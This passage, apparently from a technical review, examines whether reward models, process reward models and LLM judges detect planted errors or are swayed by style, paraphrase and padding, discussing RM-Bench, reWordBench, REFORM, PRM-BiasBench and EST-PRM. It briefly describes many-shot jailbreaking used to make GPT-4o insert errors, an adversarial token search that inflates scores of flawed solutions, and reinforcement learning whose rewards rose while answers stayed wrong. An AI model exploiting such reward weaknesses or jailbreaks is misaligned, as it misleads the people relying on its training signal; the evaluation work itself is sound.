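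*reWordBench* (2025) instead measures invariance by how much pairwise accuracy falls after edits that preserve meaning. This misses any edit that changes both scores by the same amount. If paraphrasing lowers the scores of the chosen and rejected answers by a point each, accuracy stays the same, but in training a paraphrased answer would score a point lower than the same answer in its original wording.

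### WorkflowPerturb

The largest worked example of these measures comes from *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, a study of workflows, which are lists of steps with links showing which steps must come first. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked what a drop in a metric's score means when a new version of a system writes a different workflow for the same task. A drop from 0.90 to 0.84 could reflect harmless rewording or the loss of an essential step.

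The test data starts with 4,973 reference workflows of at least five steps, taken from an existing benchmark. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, edited each workflow in three ways. The "missing steps" edit deletes steps, and "compressed steps" merges several steps into one. "Description changes" rewords steps without altering their meaning, to test whether scores stay the same when only the wording changes. Each edit was applied to 10%, 30% and 50% of the steps in separate versions, giving nine versions per workflow and 44,757 in total.

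Automatic checks counted the changed steps and sent failures back for another attempt. GPT-4o's first attempts failed for 17.7% of the deletions, 27.5% of the mergers and 44.7% of the rewordings. After repeated attempts, in which other models handled the hard cases, at most 1.3% of any type still failed, and the team repaired these separately. The team also read 90 of the finished versions and found one bad edit, a merger that omitted the step of sending a package.

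The share of steps removed can differ from the severity level's label because the procedure rounds up to whole steps. A workflow of six steps, the median length, loses one, two or three steps depending on the level, so the 10% level removes 17% of it and the 30% level removes 33%.

Seven metrics scored each version against its reference. Graph F1 and Chain F1 measure how much of the structure remains, and BLEU and GLEU measure word overlap. BERTScore compares the meanings of paired steps using a language model's numerical representations of them. Kendall's tau is used here to compare the order of steps within a workflow. The last metric is a GPT-4o judge's score from 0 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. None of these is a trained reward model, and all of them use the reference, which a reward model normally does not have.

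Kanda and colleagues define a metric's sensitivity as the average of its decline over the two intervals between levels. If s₁₀, s₃₀ and s₅₀ are the mean scores at the three levels,

sensitivity = ½ [(s₁₀ − s₃₀)/0.20 + (s₃₀ − s₅₀)/0.20] = 2.5 (s₁₀ − s₅₀)

The middle score enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. A straight-line fit would not solve the problem, because with three evenly spaced levels its slope has exactly the same size. The paper points out the cancellation and reports the slope for each interval as well. These are the results for missing steps, with positive slopes for falling scores:

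| Metric | 10% | 30% | 50% | Sensitivity | Slope, 10–30% | Slope, 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Chain F1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| GLEU | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
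| GPT-4o judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0.21 |

BERTScore's score falls from 0.81 to 0.68 and then rises to 0.72 as more steps are deleted, so its sensitivity of 0.24 does not represent a weak but steady response. This pattern occurs because the study pairs steps by position, comparing the first step of the damaged workflow with the first step of the reference, and so on until the shorter list ends. Heavier deletion leaves fewer pairs, an average of 3.0 at the 50% level compared with 5.5 at the 10% level, and the early steps that remain are the least likely to have moved out of position.

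The judge has a higher sensitivity than Graph F1, but nearly all of its decline comes before the 30% level. On its original scale, the average mark falls from about 3.2 to 1.8 and then only to 1.6. The pattern is the same for compressed steps, with slopes of 1.16 and 0.24. The scoring instructions may contribute to this leveling off, because they reserve a mark of 2 for a workflow that omits several key steps, and a workflow that has lost a third of its steps already fits that description.

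The formula also starts at the 10% level, so it leaves out the drop in score from the reference to the mildest damage, which is the only drop for a model like B.

The rewordings show which metrics respond to harmless edits. The judge's score stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 at all three levels, while BLEU fell from 0.85 to 0.50. BLEU is the most sensitive metric in the table, but it is as sensitive to harmless rewording as to merged steps (0.88 for both). Graph F1 also fell, from 0.97 to 0.85, although the rewordings left the structure intact. Graph F1 matches steps by sentence similarity, so a heavily reworded step may no longer count as a match.

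### Smooth averages and uneven outputs

An average score can fall in a straight line while many individual scores don't move. Suppose each added error has a 40% chance of lowering a reward model's score by one point, independently of the other errors, and otherwise has no effect. The average score falls by 0.4 per error, but 60% of the answers with one error show no drop, and neither do 13% of those with four. A model whose score falls by one point with every error on 40% of prompts and never changes on the other 60% would have the same averages, even though it misses the errors on most prompts.

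To tell these cases apart, the tester can report the share of series with no drop at each level, and calculate tau within each series before averaging. Reward Auditor, a testing method for reward models, compares whole distributions of scores.

In WorkflowPerturb, for example, Kanda and colleagues suggested an alarm for missing steps that goes off when Graph F1 or Chain F1 is below 0.75, a threshold close to the average score at the 30% level. It caught 99.7% of the workflows at the 50% level but missed 41.6% of those at the 30% level. It also went off for 21.5% of the workflows with half their steps harmlessly reworded. Some of the misses follow from the formula for Graph F1, under which a six-step workflow that loses two steps can still score 0.80.

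*AgentCollabBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents work together, found a similar contrast when it tested its own metrics at low, medium and high levels of disturbance. The average for one metric rose clearly, from 0.072 to 0.110 to 0.261, but the rank correlation between level and score was only 0.146 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.308). Differences between test items may explain part of this, since an item with a high score at the low level can outrank another item at the high level. Calculating tau within each series removes this effect.

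### Confidence intervals

The versions in a graded series are not independent pieces of evidence. They share a prompt and most of their words, so if a reward model knows little about Apollo 11 it will probably misjudge several versions at once. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which edits each test example in several ways, warns that treating related edits as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. Its solution is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, with whole examples as the unit. For graded series the procedure is:

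1. From the N prompts in the test, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take every version of its answer, including the harmless controls. Include them all twice if the prompt came up twice.
3. Calculate the measure, such as average tau, on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

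To compare two reward models, the tester uses the same draw of prompts for both and records the difference each time. If several prompts share a source, such as one encyclopedia article, the tester should draw sources instead of prompts. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) draws from 29 base tasks in this way, keeping all variants of a task together, for both the slope and the difference between the first and last levels.

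The choice of unit can matter a good deal. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) has 1,200 comparisons of research proposals, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The effect grows with the number of comparisons per prompt and with their similarity. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard formula for it, the design effect:

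design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

Here m is the average number of comparisons per group, and ρ is the correlation between comparisons in the same group. A five-version series has ten pairs, so 100 prompts give 1,000 pairs. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 357 independent ones. Adding prompts therefore narrows the interval more than adding levels to each series. With only a few dozen prompts, even a bootstrap by prompt can give intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula-based intervals for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items.

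## Do reward models that score whole answers notice planted errors?

Researchers used planted errors to test automatic text metrics before they tested reward models this way. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested metrics for translations, summaries and open-ended text. Most of these metrics, like reward models, use a pretrained language model to assess the text, so a weakness in that model can affect the score.

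The procedure first scores a set of human-written texts as a baseline. It then damages every text in the same way, and a metric fails if the damaged set doesn't score lower. More severe damage should lower the score further, so texts with 20% cut off should score below texts with 10% cut off. Truncation exposed faults in seven families of metrics, including BERTScore and ROUGE, more than any other kind of damage in the catalogue.

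Worthless text could even outscore good text. The metric UniEval asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. He et al. replaced the summaries with a fixed text that says only that it is coherent, consistent and relevant. It scored 0.905, while human-written summaries scored 0.864.

Another finding is more directly relevant to reward models because it concerns where in a text the error falls. The metric MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts, using a language model's internal representation of each. In one experiment, He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens.

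| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 (−1.3%) | 0.037 (−96.1%) |
| Middle | 0.898 (−6.5%) | 0.100 (−89.7%) |
| End | 0.005 (−99.4%) | 0.036 (−96.3%) |

The score from MAUVE with GPT-2 falls at all three positions, so it would pass a test that checked only the order of the scores, and its fault is visible only in the size of the drop.

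He and colleagues attribute the result to MAUVE's use of only the final token's representation, which the language model builds by "attention", a weighting of the tokens that came before. GPT-2 puts most of its weight on recent tokens, so damage at the start has little influence on the final representation. RoBERTa puts heavy weight on particular tokens wherever they are. The explanation fits the scores, but the team didn't test it by altering the attention and checking whether the scores changed. Both models also give a lot of weight to the first token, yet GPT-2's score hardly moved when that token became random, so high attention to a token evidently doesn't guarantee that an error there affects the score.

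A typical reward model also computes its score from the internal state at the end of the output, so it could miss early errors in the same way. Training on preferences can prevent this by teaching the model to carry information about an early mistake through to the end. A tester can check by planting the same error at different places in an answer.

### One wrong word and one extra clause

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models with planted errors and gives three short answers about Schrödinger's cat as an example. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer false, but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer then raised its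 score by 0.19, to 4.66. The extra clause is true and may deserve some credit, but hardly enough to make up for naming the wrong phenomenon.

To build such pairs on a larger scale, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of chat requests, and removed 286 that didn't depend on factual knowledge. This left 519.
2. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each.
3. They got GPT-4o to put factual errors into the answer by many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with requests that it would normally refuse.
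4. People checked both versions. If the original contained an error or the damaged version didn't, the team dropped the prompt.

The paper gives the number of surviving pairs as 183 in one place and 129 in another, but either figure is only about a tenth of the benchmark. The wrong answers in the mathematics and code sections contain natural errors. The team collected these answers by having GPT-4o attempt each problem several times and checking the attempts automatically. The safety section compares refusals with compliant answers. The overall RM-Bench results are therefore a poor measure of whether reward models notice planted factual errors, and the chat results are the relevant ones.

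### Crossing style with correctness

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had it strip the formatting from each answer, and then summarise the plain version. Every correct answer and every wrong answer thus exists in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong answer, concise | Wrong answer, detailed | Wrong answer, detailed and formatted |
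|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the "Easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "Hard" ones the wrong answer does. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for correctness and 0.8 for more elaborate style. The correct answer leads by 1.3 points in Easy comparisons and by 0.5 in Normal ones, but trails by 0.3 in Hard ones. This invented model responds to every error and still gets every Hard comparison wrong. Low Hard accuracy means style outweighs correctness, and Normal accuracy is the better guide to whether the model responds to errors at all.

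The styles do not match exactly, however. In the chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351. With formatting, the averages are 489 and 423. A reward model that favours length would get some Normal comparisons wrong for that reason alone. The concise versions average 40 tokens, and a summary that short can easily omit a planted error, so anyone who copies this design should check that the error is still there after each rewrite.

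Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, scored 74.7% on Normal comparisons but 46.6% on Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on Easy comparisons and 69.4% on Hard ones. Its high Hard score is partly due to a preference for plainer answers, so Hard accuracy alone is no better a measure of sensitivity than Easy accuracy.

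One possible remedy is to score correctness separately from qualities such as verbosity, as Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does. But its correctness score clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in the safety section. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### RM-Bench since 2024

Newer reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a series of models on a larger and more carefully selected set of preferences. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the 2024 leader on all three kinds of comparison. *ReasonGRM* (2025) includes results for RM-R1, a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column, the gap between Easy and Hard, is a rough measure of how much style affects the choice.

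| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
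| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B (2025) | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports that another Skywork model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averages 92.8% over the three kinds of comparison. To reach that average, the model must score at least 78% on Hard comparisons, even if its Easy and Normal accuracy is perfect. *RightDiff* claims the best result on RM-Bench with an average of 76.1%, but it does not compare against the second Skywork series.

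Progress on planted factual errors has been slower than these averages suggest. From the 2024 Skywork model to RM-R1, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 91.8% in mathematics and from 54.5% to 74.1% in code, but only from 69.5% to 74.2% in chat. RightDiff's larger model gets 73.1% in chat, and SOLAR had already reached 78.6% in 2024. A likely reason is that a model can check a calculation by working through it, but can't recognise a false statement about the world without knowing the fact. Natural errors may be even harder to detect, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models struggled more with them than with errors requested in a prompt.

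Style bias also returns when developers train on ordinary preference data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on the 2024 Skywork data, and it reached only 42.4% on Hard comparisons. They cite earlier work that found that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

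To weaken the link, they estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench. They then chose weights that should make the model worse at Easy comparisons and better at Hard ones, and trained it again:

| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

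Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. The new weights made the model less responsive to style but no better at detecting errors. A tester who looked only at Hard accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had become much more sensitive to errors. The team also used RM-Bench to help choose the weights, so the gain may be smaller on other tests of style bias. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

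### When the score moves for no good reason

RM-Bench varies style in only three ways. *reWordBench* applies 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The edits should not change which answer is better, although some make both answers worse.

One of them reveals a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct answers always give the final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong ones always give it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent sensitivity to wrong answers was sensitivity to the format.

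The same thing can happen in a graded degradation test if a language model adds the errors. Each edit may also leave a trace of the language model's style, so the score could fall smoothly as severity increases even if the reward model detected none of the false claims. Harmless edits by the same language model would leave similar traces, so the drop for a planted error is evidence that the reward model is sensitive to errors only to the extent that it exceeds the drop for a harmless edit.

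reWordBench tested ten leading reward models, seven standard and three generative, and all became less accurate when the pairs were edited. The standard model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

They then trained a model to be less responsive to wording. For an answer y with human rating s and a paraphrase y′, training minimises

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

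The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the answer's score and the paraphrase's. The constant α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained the same way but without the second term. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the edited ones.

| RewardBench category | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
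|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases alone also helped with typos, added text and other edits that were not in the training data. But accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The smaller drop in Safety is not an improvement, because the model with the penalty is less accurate both before and after the edits. Invariance tests need a control as much as sensitivity tests do, because a useless reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass any invariance test.

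### Editing only the preferred answer

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, edited only the preferred answer, which exposes penalties that reWordBench misses because it edits both answers in a pair. If W is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, and W′ is the share after the edit, their measure is in essence

drop in win rate = 100 × (W − W′) / W

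They trained reward models from Mistral 7B on two datasets of preferences about helpfulness and harm, HH-RLHF and PKU BeaverTails. Without edits, the win rates on 512 test pairs from each dataset were 63.28% and 68.75%. These rates are so low that a relative drop of 21% on HH-RLHF or 27% on BeaverTails would bring the model down to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Llama 3 70B made four kinds of edit: it padded the wording, put harmful words in capitals, repeated them or misspelled them. None of these should turn a preferred answer into a worse one than its rival, so this is closer to an invariance test than to a degradation test. Three of the paper's examples show how far a score can move:

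| Edit | Preferred answer before | Preferred answer after | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded wording | 4.63 | −15.44 | 4.50 |
| Harmful words in capitals | 1.71 | −0.34 | 1.45 |
| Harmful words repeated | 3.28 | −8.38 | 2.08 |

In the first example, the edit moved the score by 20 points, while the two answers had originally been about an eighth of a point apart. But these examples were selected, and the edits are not entirely harmless. The padded version is very hard to read and breaks off mid-sentence, so it deserves a lower score, though not 20 points lower. In all three examples, the edit also changed the user's question, so part of the change in score may come from the new prompt having a different offset.

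Pathmanathan and Huang's remedy, called REFORM, uses the reward model to find its own failures. A language model trained to write preferred answers generates a new one, favouring at each step whichever of its five most probable tokens gives the lowest reward. The result should still be a preferred kind of answer, but with a low score. The same method in reverse produces bad answers with high scores. Adding the successful cases to the training data increased its size by about 10%, and the retrained models' win rates fell less, on average, under the four edits. On unedited pairs, the win rates fell slightly, to 62.69% and 67.01%.

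### One dose or several

Of these tests, only the one that He and colleagues designed for text metrics allows for graded damage, with truncation as its example. The tests of reward models each use a single level of damage. RM-Bench compares a correct answer with one wrong answer, and doesn't control how many errors the wrong answer contains. Its three styles are graded only by how elaborate they are. reWordBench and the REFORM tests apply each edit at one fixed strength. A reward model could therefore score well on any of them even if errors after the first didn't lower its reward any further.

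No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken a fixed set of answers, planted one, two, three or more factual errors in each, and reported how the scores of standard reward models changed. The well-known benchmarks don't contain such a result, but the field is large and one could easily be in an appendix.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) is one of two recent papers that come close to testing whether reward models notice planted errors. It plots reward against the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, and doesn't vary the number of errors. The reward comes from a formula that counts supported claims, much as a rubric grader counts criteria, rather than from a learned preference model. The experiment still exposes a clear fault in the formula, which rewards a true but irrelevant claim as much as a relevant one.

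*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) varies the number of errors. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team then inserted false facts or harmful content at different places, with one insertion per 1,000 tokens. The shortest answers therefore contain one error and the longest contain eight, at the same density. If a reward model's score dropped by the same amount at every length, the model might be responding to error density or only to the first error. Planting one, two, four and eight errors in the same 8,000-token answer would distinguish between these explanations.

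## Do process reward models notice broken reasoning?

When an answer with several planted errors gets a single score, the tester can't see which errors lowered it. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the question and the steps so far, so the tester can check whether the score falls at the step with the planted error. But choosing among several solutions requires combining the step scores into one score per solution, and the rule for combining them affects how much a bad step counts.

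### From step scores to one score

The choice of rule depends on what the step scores mean. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, use the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, they use the lowest step score. A third option is the mean, which Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, analyse. The rules can disagree widely, as these invented scores for a five-step solution show:

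| Solution | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Step 3 wrong | 0.95, 0.93, 0.10, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Steps 3 and 4 wrong | 0.95, 0.93, 0.10, 0.15, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The last step's score barely reflects either error, because the scores recover afterwards. A model that estimates the chance of success should keep its scores low until the solution corrects the mistake. The last-step rule therefore works only if the final score still reflects the earlier error, much as MAUVE's score depended on whether GPT-2's final token still reflected damage at the start.

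The minimum step score reflects a single bad step however long the solution is, but a second error changes nothing unless its step scores lower than the first. The minimum is also vulnerable to false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, 18% of correct ten-step solutions will contain at least one flagged step. *MedPRMBench* used the minimum to pick the best of 64 answers to medical exam questions, and in five of six settings the picks were right less often than a majority vote. It did not compare the minimum with other ways of combining step scores, so the fault may lie in the scores rather than in the use of the minimum.

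The mean keeps falling as errors accumulate, which suits a graded test, but each error lowers it less in a longer solution. A drop of 0.84 at one step lowers the mean by 0.17 in a five-step solution and by 0.017 in a fifty-step solution.

The rule also determines where added text can raise a score. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions. They put the tokens after the solution for Skywork but had to put them before it for Qwen, because text after the first error can't raise the minimum. On eight solutions not used in the search, the tokens raised the score of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.31 to 0.92, while Qwen's score fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that taking the minimum protected Qwen. But the score of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, which uses the last step, rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, so the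 rule can't fully explain the difference.

### Eight edits to mathematical solutions

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench for their static tests, which involve no such search. They had GPT-4o make eight types of edit to examples from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the errors. Four types leave the reasoning intact and should not change the score. The other four change or remove the question, or add a false assumption to the reasoning. The table gives the mean change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

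| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
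| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Both models passed the invariance tests. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved most scores by less than 0.1. However, the team reviewed pairs by hand only if the score had moved by more than 0.5, so this review could remove doubtful edits only if they had large effects.

The results for broken logic are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues describe opposite failures, in which Skywork reliably penalises a question from another problem and Qwen hardly reacts. Their plots support this, showing a peak for Skywork at a drop of about 0.8 and most of Qwen's changes near zero. But in their table, Qwen's average drop is larger than Skywork's. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is hard to reconcile with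 a reliable penalty, so the claim of opposite failures on this edit needs checking against the raw scores.

The plots and the table are more consistent on Qwen's response to false assumptions. Its score often fell by a full point, but in many other cases it didn't change. If every solution had lost either one point or nothing, the mean change of −0.78 would imply that Qwen penalised 78% of them and missed about a fifth, despite the large mean drop.

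Some of the missed cases may not be failures. In the paper's example of a false assumption, the edited step supposes that a and b are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, a lenient grader could reasonably ignore it. Other solutions may have contained an error before the edit. One of the paper's examples of harmless rewording starts from a step that solves 8x = 12 as x = 3, when the answer is 1.5. A model that had already scored such a solution near zero could barely lower the score further.

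### Fluency or agreement with the question?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. The static tests don't support this well. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, but it produced the largest average drop in score for both models. For example, both tend to give a lower score when the question is changed to put Jeff's workplace 8 miles away and the solution still has him walking 3 miles. None of the eight edits made correct reasoning clumsy, which would be the obvious test of whether fluency raises the score. The paper's reinforcement-learning experiment is stronger evidence, because rewards rose while answers stayed wrong. The conclusion is still too broad, since the static tests covered only two models, both open and built for mathematics.

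In an earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a reading that fits these results better. They sampled 32 solutions per question from a small mathematical model and scored them at the last step with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. Then they altered the input and measured how far each score moved in either direction. Across four sets of problems, removing the question had the least effect, pairing the solution with another question had a moderate effect, and changing the question's numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Number changes and mismatched questions fall in the same order in Tiwari and colleagues' table.

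Removing the question also made little difference when the Skywork model chose between solutions. A 7-billion-parameter solver answered 64.4% of the questions correctly on average over four benchmarks. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when the Skywork model chose the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when it did so without the question.

Xu and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude from this that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent without understanding the problem. A solution usually restates enough of the problem for a reader to check its arithmetic, and removing the question doesn't make any step false. If the original solution was right, changing the numbers in the question makes it wrong, so a large change in score is correct. The plots show absolute changes, so they don't separate deserved drops from undeserved rises. The mismatched question is stronger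 evidence for their conclusion. It makes the solution at least as wrong as new numbers do, so a verifier should penalise it as heavily, but the scores moved less, possibly because changed numbers contradict the solution directly, while an unrelated question may contain nothing to compare with it.

MedPRMBench ran a similar test in medicine. It trained a process reward model from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and then replaced each question with another of similar length from the same source. The step scores moved by only 0.04 on average, and the model's verdict stayed the same on 96.7% of steps. One type of planted error ignores the patient's circumstances, for example by giving a child an adult dose. Even on those steps, the verdict stayed the same 96.6% of the time when the question described a different patient. An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the step might also be wrong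 for the new patient, but such a high rate suggests that the model usually detects these errors from the reasoning alone.

The wording of a step can help reveal whether it is wrong. In another check, the team trained a simple word-frequency classifier on single steps, without the question or the surrounding reasoning, and compared correct and wrong steps of equal length and similar position. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong step, the classifier would identify the wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A process reward model could therefore gain some of its accuracy on planted errors without following the argument.

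### Padding and reordering

EST-PRM tests whether scores still reflect correctness after an edit changes the form of a solution. Shihab and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and put a plausible error midway through half of the solutions. They then made three kinds of edit that should not affect whether the final answer is correct: adding redundant steps, reordering steps that don't depend on one another, and inserting expressions such as "clearly". After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

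The main measure is the correlation between a model's score for a solution and whether the final answer is right. The table gives this correlation before any edit and how far it fell after padding or reordering. The last two columns give the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

| Model | Correlation before edits | Loss from padding | Loss from reordering | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
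|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The first column of figures is EST-PRM's closest measure of error detection, and even the best correlation is modest. RLHFlow's scores look robust only because they had so little correlation with correctness to begin with. Among the other models, reordering was the most damaging change for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and padding was the most damaging for Qwen and DeepSeek. Confident words lowered every model's correlation by 0.02 or less.

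For a mean, Shihab and colleagues derive the effect of padding exactly. If a solution has k steps with an average score r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score r̄_new, then

change in score = m / (k + m) × (r̄_new − r̄)

provided that the original steps keep their scores. In the invented example, the solution with one wrong step had a mean of 0.76. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each would raise it to 0.81 without repairing anything. The minimum would have stayed at 0.10. Qwen's 47.6% may therefore owe as much to the way of combining its scores as to the model itself.

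That percentage also doesn't measure how much the scores rose. An increase from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as a rise, and low scores are common in a set where half the solutions have planted errors. For Math-Shepherd, padding raised 22.4% of the scores by more than a tenth, but the average score fell by 0.027.

Invalid edits also weaken the reordering results. In a sample of 500 edited solutions, annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones. The team removed the invalid cases it found, but the unchecked solutions probably include some in which the new order broke the argument, and those deserve a lower score. However, this can't explain why a plot of Math-Shepherd's scores shows that scores for solutions with planted errors tended to rise after reordering, while those for correct solutions stayed roughly the same.

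### A wrong step with a right answer

In all these tests, damaging the reasoning may also make the final answer wrong. A model could then give a lower score by checking only the answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) separated reasoning errors from answer errors in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They tested LLM judges rather than process reward models, but their design would work for both.

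The judges form part of a published metric. Pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts a solution only if a judge also approves its reasoning, so that lucky guesses don't count. To check the judges, the team took 720 solutions with correct answers to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged versions of each:

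1. One number in the middle of the reasoning changes, and the final answer stays right. The number never appears in the question or the answer.
2. The last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the right answer follows the gap.
3. The final answer changes, and the reasoning stays intact.
4. The same wrong answer replaces the right one everywhere it occurs, so the reasoning appears to support it.

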